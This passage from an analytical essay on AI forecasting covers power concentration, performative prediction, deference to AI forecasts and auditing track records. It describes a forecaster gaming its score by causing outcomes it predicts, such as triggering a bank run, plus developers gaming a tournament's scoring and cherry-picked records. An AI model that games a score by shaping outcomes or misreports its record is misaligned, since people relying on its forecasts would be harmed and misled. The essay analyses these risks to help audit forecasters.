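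Officials do sometimes act on what AI produces. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report prepared with AI described a Chinese ship carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military began planning a response (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report was about the present and came as ordinary intelligence, not as a probability from an outside forecaster. Governments seem to act more readily on AI output when it arrives in a form they already trust, whether or not it is accurate.

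### Would private foresight help a few people take power?

The researcher Rose Hadshar has made one of the fullest cases that AI could put extreme power in a few hands. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes three routes, which could reinforce each other. A small group could use AI to seize control of institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or stop everyone else from understanding what is happening. Her argument doesn't depend on forecasting, but private foresight would fit into it as follows:

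1. A few organisations have much better AI than everyone else.
2. They understand events sooner and choose better moves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also published her essay, Hadshar imagines them making deals and turning the public against their opponents more than building robot armies.
3. Successful moves bring money and allies, which pay for better AI.
4. People outside these organisations notice too late to resist together.

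The argument depends on a large lead. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving now, she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration. A hypothetical coup roughly illustrates how much the size of the lead matters. Suppose the plotters would lose four times as much from failure as they would gain from success, so they need an 80% chance of success, and their opportunities offer a 50% chance on average. Without good forecasts, they would never try. A forecaster that typically disagreed with that average by 14 points would find an opportunity above 80% less than 2% of the time. At 24 points, the figure from Alexander's chess anchor, it would find one about 11% of the time. A lead less than twice as large would therefore produce more than six times as many opportunities. A government with the same forecaster could also see these opportunities and remove most of them.

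The research organisation Forethought, where Hadshar works, makes the case for sharing. Its *Design sketches* (2026) imagines that anyone could get a forecast as good as a superforecaster's through something like a web search. If many people have similar analyses, it argues, manipulating public opinion or exploiting private knowledge becomes much harder. For example, if a president is planning to postpone an election and only his advisers know how likely that is, his opponents find out when he announces it. A public forecast that rose from 5% to 40% over three months would give courts, parties and foreign governments time to prepare.

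Forethought doesn't assume this will happen. It warns that if spending more on computing keeps improving the forecasts, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. In a separate essay on AI and public understanding, Forethought considers the possibility that an elite keeps good information for itself while everyone else's information gets worse.

The intelligence market's accurate private forecasts gave the agencies very little power, but the main obstacle was bureaucratic politics. A small group has much less of that, so the market's record is only weak evidence against Hadshar's argument. If a bureaucracy acts on one forecast in fifty, the 0.11 units per decision shrink to about 0.002, while five people who trust their system and act on all its forecasts get the full 0.11. A company's founders or a ruler's inner circle could also ignore the forecasts they dislike, but they wouldn't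 need an agency's approval to use the others.

The record is at least as much of a problem for Forethought's argument. If trained analysts ignored accurate forecasts on their own network, voters and judges may ignore public ones. Forethought partly anticipates this, saying such tools need a champion inside each organisation who is willing to risk their reputation on them. Some of the benefit could remain even if most people never looked at the forecasts, as long as newspapers, opposition parties and courts did.

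Another weakness of sharing is that public forecasts can also help a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in 2014 that coups are largely coordination games, in which soldiers try to join the side they expect to win. Hadshar similarly argues that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because everyone believed it had already won. A trusted public forecast that a coup will fail would keep soldiers loyal, but a forecast that it will succeed could lead enough of them to join the plotters for the coup to succeed.

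### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized this problem for models whose predictions affect the data later used to evaluate them. For a yes-or-no question, let q(f) be the chance that the event happens after a forecaster publishes the probability f. The forecast is "performatively stable" if q(f) = f, meaning that the published probability is correct once its own effects are included. It is "performatively optimal" if no other forecast would get a better expected score once its effects are included. The stable forecast and the optimal one can be very different.

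Suppose donors and volunteers follow a trusted forecaster, so that a candidate's chance of winning is 20% plus half the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the true chance becomes 50%. After seeing many such candidates win half the time, the forecaster lowers its forecast to 50%, which lowers the true chance to 45%. Repeated corrections bring the forecast to 40%, where it matches the true chance. The corrections converge because each one-point change in the forecast moves the candidate's chance by less than a point.

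The expected Brier score in this example is 0.20 + 0.10f. The honest, stable forecast of 40% scores 0.24, but a forecaster can get the best score, 0.20, by publishing 0% and thereby cutting the candidate's chance to 20%. When forecasts affect the outcome, a scoring rule that would otherwise reward honesty can therefore reward sabotage.

A forecaster's owner could also help the candidate by publishing 60% instead of 40%. This raises the candidate's chance from 40% to 50% and worsens the expected score on that question by 0.02. Across a record of 100 questions, the average worsens by 0.0002, which is one-fiftieth of the 0.01 standard error in the earlier example. An owner who was honest about everything else could therefore tilt a few important elections without visibly damaging the track record that makes people trust the system.

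A forecaster could set off or prevent a bank run without misstating anything. Suppose that if the published chance of failure is below 20%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the published chance is 20% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 98% chance of failing. Forecasts of 5% and 98% would then both be accurate once published, and a forecaster that always published one or the other in such cases would be perfectly calibrated.

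| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.020 |

The forecast that destroys the bank gets the better score. It would also seem to show an enormous edge. If the market price was 5% just before publication, the forecaster would beat it by about 0.86 on average. Training an AI only on old questions doesn't reward it for causing the outcomes it predicts, because its practice forecasts never reach depositors. An AI trained on the results of its own published forecasts might learn to do this even if nobody intended it.

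Useful warnings have the opposite problem. Suppose a forecaster gives an attack a 60% chance, and the government sends reinforcements that cut the chance to 10%. The forecast's expected Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, although the warning may have saved a city. If the government reinforces whenever the forecast is above 30%, no single forecast can be right, because any number above 30% cuts the chance to 10% and any other number leaves it at 60%. The forecaster has to give two probabilities, one with reinforcements and one without.

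Real reactions to forecasts are probably much weaker than in these examples. In a 2020 paper, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that people shown a candidate's probability of winning thought the race was less close than people shown the expected vote share. In a game that imitated an election, lopsided odds made players less likely to pay the cost of voting. That would hurt the favourite if the favourite's supporters became complacent, but the game can't show how large the effect is on election day. An AI forecaster that millions of people consulted could have more influence than today's election models, particularly if it had few competitors.

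### Is prediction a form of power?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a broader objection in *Prophecy* (2026), a book about prediction and power from ancient oracles to AI. Harford quotes her as saying that the only certain way to know where a person will be tomorrow "is to make them be there." Someone who wants accurate predictions therefore has a reason to make people more predictable, and someone with enough power can make a prediction come true. Harford shares some of her unease about highly accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control.

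Her case is most convincing for predictions about individuals. In a 2021 essay in *Wired*, she argued that predictions about who should get a loan or a job can fulfil themselves, and that they treat people as things instead of as agents who can change. A bank that rejects applicants because it expects them to default never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its predictions about them can't be proved wrong.

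Hadshar's essay includes a fictional political scenario in which a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council's economic models, which run on one of the companies' AI, predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse. The plan to block it is quietly dropped, so nobody learns whether the prediction was accurate. The company gains power in this story because officials rely on its forecasts, and it would gain just as much if the forecasts were bad.

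The best reply to Véliz is that predicting an event and controlling it are different abilities, and we can distinguish them by scoring forecasts. Preseen's system didn't decide where the Pope would travel, and the bots that tied with Metaculus' Pros had no influence over how many cars Tesla delivered. Refusing to forecast also wouldn't remove predictions from politics. A minister who starts a war is already predicting how it will end, usually without stating a probability that anyone could later check. Scored forecasts make such people easier to hold to account, which may be one reason senior officials have resisted them.

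That reply works for forecasts that cannot affect the result or that face competition from other forecasters, but not for the rejected borrower or the bank run. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants to rely on prediction "up to the point of decision" and on human judgement from there, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*. That can work when a forecaster privately advises an official about a hurricane. But if a forecaster publicly predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may empty it before any official has a decision to make.

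## Deciding when to defer to an AI forecast

An official who receives an accurate forecast still has to decide how far to change her mind. Philosophers have long argued about the same choice with human experts. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski defends pre-emption, the view that when someone learns what an authority believes, that belief should replace their own reasons on the question. Jennifer Lackey defends the rival total-evidence view, that people should treat the authority's opinion as strong evidence and weigh it along with everything else they know.

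The main argument for pre-emption is that if a system is right more often than its user, she will do worse on average by overriding it. The main argument against it is that someone who sets aside all her own reasons can't notice when the authority is badly wrong. For example, a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day should refuse. Defenders of pre-emption reply that she should then stop treating the doctor as an authority, but that means she should still use some of her own knowledge.

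In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger objects that pre-emption does especially badly when both sides lean the same way. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and an AI and an analyst have entirely separate evidence about it. The AI's evidence alone justifies a forecast of 10%, and the analyst's alone justifies 30%. The two bodies of evidence together justify about 4.5%, because each makes the event less likely. Pre-emption, which means adopting the AI's forecast, gives 10%, and averaging gives 20%, so both are too high.

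Someone who wants to defer must also choose which forecaster to trust. In 2001 Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past record. For AI forecasters, the past record is the most useful. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any probability, so a novice learns little from its explanation. Goldman also pointed out that extra supporters add no evidence if they only repeat one person's view, and two AI forecasters built on the same model come close to doing that.

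Some philosophers doubt that an accurate record is enough to justify deferring to an AI forecast. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however well they predict. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar objection by saying that a system can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. They seem to be right about single probabilities, since people rely on barometers, which understand nothing. But unlike a meteorologist, a user who has only the barometer's record doesn't know when it will mislead.

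### When 30% should become 10%

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a finance minister will resign by March, and a well-tested AI forecaster estimates 10%. If her 30% comes from newspapers that the AI has also read, she should move all the way to 10%, because her forecast is a less accurate reading of the same evidence.

Now suppose the newspapers had left her at 15%, and she went up to 30% when a friend in the minister's office said the minister was clearing his desk. Her odds rose from 0.176 to 0.429, so she treated the news as 2.4 times as likely if he is about to resign as if he isn't. The AI's forecast doesn't include this news, so she should use that forecast in place of her own reading of the newspapers and then adjust it for what her friend said. Multiplying the AI's odds of 0.111 by 2.4 gives 0.27, or a probability of 21%.

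This answer applies pre-emption to the evidence they share and the total-evidence view to the rest. It gives the wrong result if the AI had already found the news on a gossip site, because she would then count it twice. If the news isn't confidential, she can tell the AI and ask for a new forecast.

Often the analyst can't name a specific fact and has only a general feel for the ministry. Suppose the AI's forecasts typically miss the best possible probability by 5 percentage points and hers miss it by 15. If neither is biased and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the weight on her own forecast that gives the smallest expected squared error is

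w = (25 − 75ρ)/(250 − 150ρ).

If her errors are independent of the AI's, she should give her own forecast a weight of 10%, which makes the combined forecast 12%. If the correlation is one-third, her weight falls to zero. The errors of people who follow the same news as the AI could easily be that correlated with its errors, so complete deference will often be right even on the total-evidence view. An analyst with enough scored forecasts can estimate her weight by running the encompassing test with the AI's forecast in place of the market price and her own forecast in place of the AI's.

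### Questions that the record doesn't cover

All of this assumes the AI's record applies to the question at hand. The evidence for parity with top humans comes from clearly worded questions that resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. The benchmark also uses only yes-or-no questions, whereas most of Good Judgment's clients want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of amounts. Nobody scores the skill of choosing what to ask, and in the firm's own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data.

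Decision-makers mostly need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a tax bill passes. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these around late 2025, and Alexander reports that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they had trouble with the concept of a condition. The experts he spoke to in November 2026, who are preparing a new benchmark, expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, though no one has published a good test of them.

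Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a decision would cause. Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections. The opposition wins 70% of the elections held in a weak economy and 30% of the others. Whoever wins, a recession follows 40% of the time if the economy was weak and 10% if it was strong. Then the chance of a recession is 31% if the opposition wins and 19% if the government does. Both forecasts are correct, but the 12-point gap is no reason to back the government, because the election result doesn't affect whether a recession follows.

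Forecasting separately for weak and strong economies removes the gap. Ten such factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a program. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though no study shows how well it works. The method fails if an important factor is missing from the list. A July post on Astral Codex Ten had suggested simply asking the AI for the causal answer, and FutureSearch added such a feature after seeing a draft. The experts Alexander later consulted weren't enthusiastic about relying on a prompt.

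### Changing one thing in a saved game

Real elections have only one winner, so nobody can score a forecast of what the loser would have done. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, get round this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilisations build cities and fight each other. The experiment works as follows:

1. Stop a game at turn 60 and give the AI a written report on every civilisation.
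2. Change one thing in a copy of the saved game, such as switching one civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold.
3. Ask the AI for forecasts with and without being told about the change.
4. Play on and score both sets against what happens in the altered game.

Being told about the changes helped all nine models in the pilot on average. The gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so the models could predict the effects of the changes to some extent.

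But a forecast can move in the right direction and still be poor. In another check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the prompt included a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Lee and colleagues use this difference to show that the model was responding to the condition's content and not just to the word "if". For users, it also suggests that a model with a decent record on ordinary questions may not do as well on hypothetical ones.

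The experiment was a small demonstration, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules. There isn't a useful human comparison yet. Ten people answered 24 questions about amounts, and their average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

### Distant events and runaway growth

On ordinary Freeciv questions, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than always answering 50%. Real-world forecasters get little practice at long-range questions because the outcomes take years to arrive. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, adds that short-term practice can teach the wrong habits. For example, the rule "Things will change more slowly than you think" may work for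 the next three months but fail over the next twenty years.

Agreement among forecasters doesn't settle when to defer to an AI forecast. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The similar estimates suggest that the AI systems reason like superforecasters, but all three could be wrong for the same reason.

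Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models make worse forecasts on one type of question. They gave about 30 language models the early weeks of 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, and asked for a range of future case counts. Two weeks ahead, more capable models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. Twenty weeks ahead, when most outbreaks had faded, the correlation was −0.41. The more capable models had detected the rapid growth and extended it too far in their high estimates. In simulated data with linear growth before a crash, they kept their advantage.

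Scores on yes-or-no questions largely hide this failure. Suppose two models both give a 90% chance that weekly cases will exceed 2,000, but the first model's high estimate is 5,000 and the second's is 500,000. If the outbreak collapses, both get a Brier score of 0.81, even though a hospital that planned for the second estimate would have wasted far more money.

The models had only the numbers and no search tools, so a full AI forecaster might do better. Naming the country and start date fixed the problem for COVID-19, but naming the episode did not help with hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, then gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. Models from different companies showed the same pattern, so checking with a second AI might not catch the error.

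### Forecasts of AI progress

AI systems and human superforecasters have also done badly at predicting AI itself. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 the top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, meaning one of the seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Willison (2026) reports that in September OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the one about the Navier–Stokes equations.

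Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened. Most of the errors went in the same direction. This is stronger evidence than a single miss on an event given a 5% chance, since such events should happen one time in twenty.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers' median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium ones: about 2054 | September 2026 |
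| Most forecasters: AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters: AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

These four tests aren't independent, because faster general progress would produce all four results. Todd also notes that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Still, a user has good reason to think a superforecaster-style answer about AI capabilities underestimates the pace of progress.

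Another danger in deferring to a forecast is misreading what it predicts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. The figure was low mainly because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution, so a paper would have had to appear by the end of 2025. For 2030 he said 40%, about twice the panel's median. An AI solved one of the problems in 2026, so his 2% would have misled anyone who read it as a forecast of mathematical progress, even though it will probably score very well.

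Users also can't simply rely on people who predicted AI progress well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions from 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, but most of its forecasts about politics and culture didn't.

### The treaty forecast that Alexander rejected

Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently put much of its money and energy into pursuing such a treaty, and he refused to accept the numbers. He argued that the question was unlike those the systems are good at, and that AI experts have beaten superforecasters on AI questions before. He also admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the systems the first time their forecasts conflicted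 with his worldview.

His first reason is sound, since nobody has scored these systems on unprecedented treaties. His second is weaker because the experts' better record is mainly on what AI can do, while this question also depends on whether two governments will sign something. Nardo's review suggests that good technical forecasters have no special skill at predicting that.

Splitting the question into steps shows how much Alexander's argument could change the forecast. Suppose a system reaches 2% by giving a 20% chance that AI frightens both governments enough, and soon enough, a 25% chance that they then agree on a treaty, and a 40% chance that the treaty uses cryptographic checks. If forecasters underestimate AI progress and the first number should be 60%, the forecast rises to 6%. To get from 2.2% to 20%, Alexander would need evidence about 11 times as likely in a world that gets the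 treaty as in one that doesn't.

The forecast also matters less to the spending of Alexander's movement than he implies. Donors need to know how much their money would raise the chance of a treaty. A campaign that raises it from 2% to 3% could be a better use of money than one that raises the chance of an equally valuable treaty from 60% to 60.5%. Alexander could accept the 2% and keep donating. A fair test of his reasons is whether he would also have dismissed a forecast of 40% as outside the systems' competence.

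### Do people defer too little or too much?

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human, such as predictions of how well business-school applicants would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

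In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. In one experiment, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way when they thought the same advice came from other people. If the analyst moved 45% of the way, she would go from 30% to 21%. That is the right amount if she has her friend's news, but too little if she has only read the newspapers.

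The participants in Logg's experiments hadn't seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference. If so, people could trust an AI forecaster too much until its first famous miss and too little afterwards. Even a perfectly calibrated system will appear to miss sometimes, because one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance will happen.

Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran an experiment with 991 participants to test whether a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improves people's forecasts. One group's assistant had instructions based on superforecasters' methods, another's was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both assistants improved accuracy by similar amounts, but when one unusual question was excluded, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the flawed one. People gained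 a lot even from the deliberately flawed assistant, so feeling helped by an AI is poor evidence that its advice is sound.

AI systems don't weigh advice perfectly either. In an earlier study by Schoenegger's group, which Knowledge at Wharton describes, language models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate after the models saw human forecasts. A simple average of the human and AI forecasts was even more accurate. Equal weighting made sense for those early models, but it would be a mistake for the analyst whose typical error is three times the AI's.

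Even people trained to use AI can defer to it too much when it is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Someone reading a forecast about next year has much less to check it against than a doctor, who can compare the advice with the patient's symptoms.

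### What deference costs when the AI is right

People who stop practising a skill may lose it. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics examined colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it for other patients. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed. In a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised maths with ordinary ChatGPT scored 17% worse than the control group once they lost access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

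Forecasting skill could be hard to rebuild, because it takes months to find out whether a forecast was good. If a ministry relies on an AI for five years and then loses access or stops trusting it, its staff will have few recent forecasts of their own to learn from, and the ministry will have little evidence of who is competent.

Deference also cuts out the shared deliberation that Harford values in forecasting exercises. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. De Neufville argues that a single probability is hard to act on unless people also know why the event is likely and what would change its chances. An AI can easily answer those questions, but only if someone asks them.

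The last drawback is that everyone who defers to the same AI makes the same mistakes at once. Suppose 20 finance ministries each have a 10% chance of missing a coming recession. On average two will miss it, whether or not they share an AI. But the chance that all 20 miss it is almost zero if they forecast independently, and 10% if they all use the same AI. Even if the AI cut each ministry's risk to 5%, it would still be far more likely than with independent forecasts that no country was prepared.

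### Would deference improve public decisions?

Alexander is hopeful because he thinks people may accept forecasts from an AI that they would reject from a human expert. People expect a computer to be precise, so an 11% chance sounds less falsely precise from an AI than from a pundit. He also thinks a well-known AI is easier to trust than an unfamiliar panel of superforecasters. If AI systems make some very good public predictions over the next decade, he thinks they could slowly rebuild the respect for expertise that experts lost through bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s.

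He also proposes that an AI could tell a voter what the country would probably look like under each candidate, but shouldn't tell her whom to choose. People could then defer to the AI on facts and still choose by their own values.

Alexander is pessimistic about the near term. Governments already keep policies that almost no expert supports, and he sees people who build AI systems post claims that their own systems would immediately correct. Describing the country under each candidate also requires causal forecasts several years ahead, and nobody has shown that AI can make these well. The case for deference is much stronger for routine public questions, such as whether a bridge will open on time or how many people will apply for a benefit next quarter. Officials can score those forecasts within months, and without them would often be guessing.

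### A procedure for one forecast

1. Write down a forecast before looking at the AI's. This keeps the skill in use and provides a record to compare with the AI's.
2. Read the exact question the AI answered, including the deadline and what counts as "yes". If it differs from the question that matters, rewrite it and ask again.
3. Check whether the system has a good record on new questions of the same kind. If the question is conditional, causal, years away or about AI progress, treat the answer as one informed opinion. For amounts that are growing fast, ask separately what could stop the growth.
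4. List any relevant facts that the AI may lack, and give it those that aren't confidential. If none remain and the record is good, adopt its forecast. If one remains, adjust the AI's odds by how much more likely that fact is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't.
5. Anyone who still disagrees should write down why, and check whether the same reason would also rule out a forecast they liked.
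6. If a mistake would be very costly, get a forecast from people who haven't seen the AI's, and test the system for honesty and consistency before relying on it.
7. Score both forecasts when the question resolves. After about 100 independent questions, use the results to decide how much weight to give each.

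## Checking an AI forecast independently

Deferring to an AI forecaster makes sense only if its track record is genuine, and the company that sells the forecasts usually keeps that record. An outsider should check first that nobody could have edited the record, then that the system couldn't have known the answers when it made its forecasts, and finally that there are enough questions to rule out luck. Forecasts on questions that won't resolve for years need other tests. A bias that appears only on questions nobody can score is the hardest fault to find.

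### Fixing the record in advance

A company can prove when it made a forecast without publishing the forecast at the time. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025), about predicting an undersea volcano, sets out the procedure:

1. Write the forecast in a file and keep the file private.
2. Compute the file's hash, a string of 64 characters, and post it in a public archive that records the date.
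3. Release the file after the outcome.
4. Anyone can then compute the hash again. If it matches, nobody has altered the file, because changing a single character would produce a completely different hash.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a forecasting contest on a public blockchain that records probabilities in hundredths of a percentage point, so a yes-or-no question has only 10,001 possible answers. If an entrant hashed its answer alone, a rival could hash all 10,001 and find the match. Entrants therefore add a random secret before hashing and reveal it later with their forecasts.

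A hash proves when a company made a forecast, but the company could commit to both 90% and 10% and later reveal only the one that did better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that nobody can selectively report a record on their system, but anyone with a blockchain address can enter, so a company could enter 50 programs and advertise only the best. An auditor should require the company to register one system in advance, and should give the worst possible score to any forecast the company doesn't reveal.

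A company can make its system appear to have an edge by leaving out a few bad forecasts. Suppose the system is exactly as accurate as the market price, and the differences between their Brier scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the company drops the 10 worst of 100 forecasts, the other 90 will show an edge of about 0.02, more than two standard errors above zero.

Cancelling questions could have the same effect. In spring 2026, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its FutureEval bot tournament. Some questions turn out to be ambiguous, but whoever cancels them shouldn't know how each system answered.

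The company shouldn't choose the questions or the scoring format either. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, left it open for 90 minutes, and chose at random which ones the Pros would answer. Even so, some developers raised their scores without forecasting any better. They noticed that certain answers, such as the number of aircraft delivered in a month, had to be whole numbers, and they put all their probability on whole numbers. Metaculus had to convert those questions to another format.

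The last check is whether the published numbers come from the record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's leaderboard comes from a simulation, and the names of well-known models in it are placeholders. Although they explain later in the paper that the leaderboard is simulated, they say in the introduction that all their numerical results come from the blockchain.

### How answers leak into backtests

A live record takes months to build, so companies often offer a backtest, in which the system answers old questions as if it didn't know what had happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the answers can leak through search results, training data and the choice of questions.

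Search engines can exclude pages published after a certain date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. Hindsight is harder to remove from the ranking of results, because today's search engines reflect which old subjects later became important. When the researchers limited a search for "wuhan" to results from before December 2018, it prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

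A model's training data can contain the answers to forecasting questions because its stated knowledge cutoff is only approximate. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When a prompt told it that the cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. This may have been a lucky guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit that month.

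The choice of questions can reveal the answer even to a system with no information from after the forecast date. Suppose that in 2025 someone ran a backtest with a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could have an answer in 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news stories can be worse. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A partial remedy is to keep only questions that would be settled by the date of the test whatever the outcome.

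Even a faint leak can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as pulling the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If w is the size of the pull, the Brier score shrinks to

(1 − w)² × the honest score.

Suppose an honest forecast would be 40% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth makes it 70% and cuts the score to 0.09. This is three-quarters of the improvement that would come from knowing the answer.

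The standard check for leakage, where a model has memorised answers from its training data, doesn't work. It compares the model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, because memorised answers help only with the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that training couldn't have included the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half. A model's training data is more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later periods, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data alone can separate the two effects.

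An auditor can test whether a model had already seen the answers by looking for a sudden jump in errors at its training cutoff date, or by comparing it with an older model that can't have seen any of them. But both methods assume a model without search tools, so they can't rule out leakage through search in a complete AI forecaster. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks the date of each factual claim before using it in a forecast. It also reports substantial leakage with both ordinary prompts and unfiltered searches.

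Metaculus distrusts claims that AI matches top human forecasters when the AI was tested on questions that had already resolved, because information about the outcomes can leak into its forecasts and because the comparisons aren't always even. In 2024, a system from the Center for AI Safety had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 such questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). But the system's score was 0.0999 before a calibration correction, which wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. An informal test on other questions later failed to reproduce the result.

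Backtests are still useful to developers, who need quick feedback. A buyer should treat a good backtest result as a reason to run a live test, with other people's forecasts hidden from the system.

### How many questions are enough?

In FutureEval's spring 2026 season, the Pros beat the bot team by 1.25 points per question on 99 shared questions, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so for a gap of that size to clear it, Metaculus would have needed

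99 × (3.62/1.25)² ≈ 830 questions.

Even with 830 questions, a true gap of 1.25 points would reach significance only half the time, because luck would shrink the measured gap as often as it enlarged it. Detecting the gap 80% of the time would take about twice as many questions, or 1,700. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take nearly six years, and both teams would have changed by then. If the Pros answered all of the bots' questions, it would take about two years.

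An auditor should also choose the measure in advance. Metaculus reports that the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If each side were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. But the average gap in scores wasn't statistically significant, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported either a clear human win or a statistical tie.

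For comparisons with a market price, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the noise depends on how far the system departs from the price. If the price is b, the forecast is p and the event's true chance is q, the variance of the difference between their Brier scores is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

It takes about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a true edge of 0.02, if the questions are evenly balanced and the system and the price differ by 15 points. The report's earlier figure of 100 questions assumed less noise and gave only about a 50% chance of confirming the edge. For an edge of 0.01 with the same 15-point difference, the estimate is about 1,400 questions. But a calibrated system with that edge would differ from the price by only 10 points, so about 620 questions would be enough.

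Testing many systems requires a stricter threshold. If an auditor tested 173 worthless bots at the 5% level, about nine would pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of systems. The table shows how this changes the figure of 350 questions.

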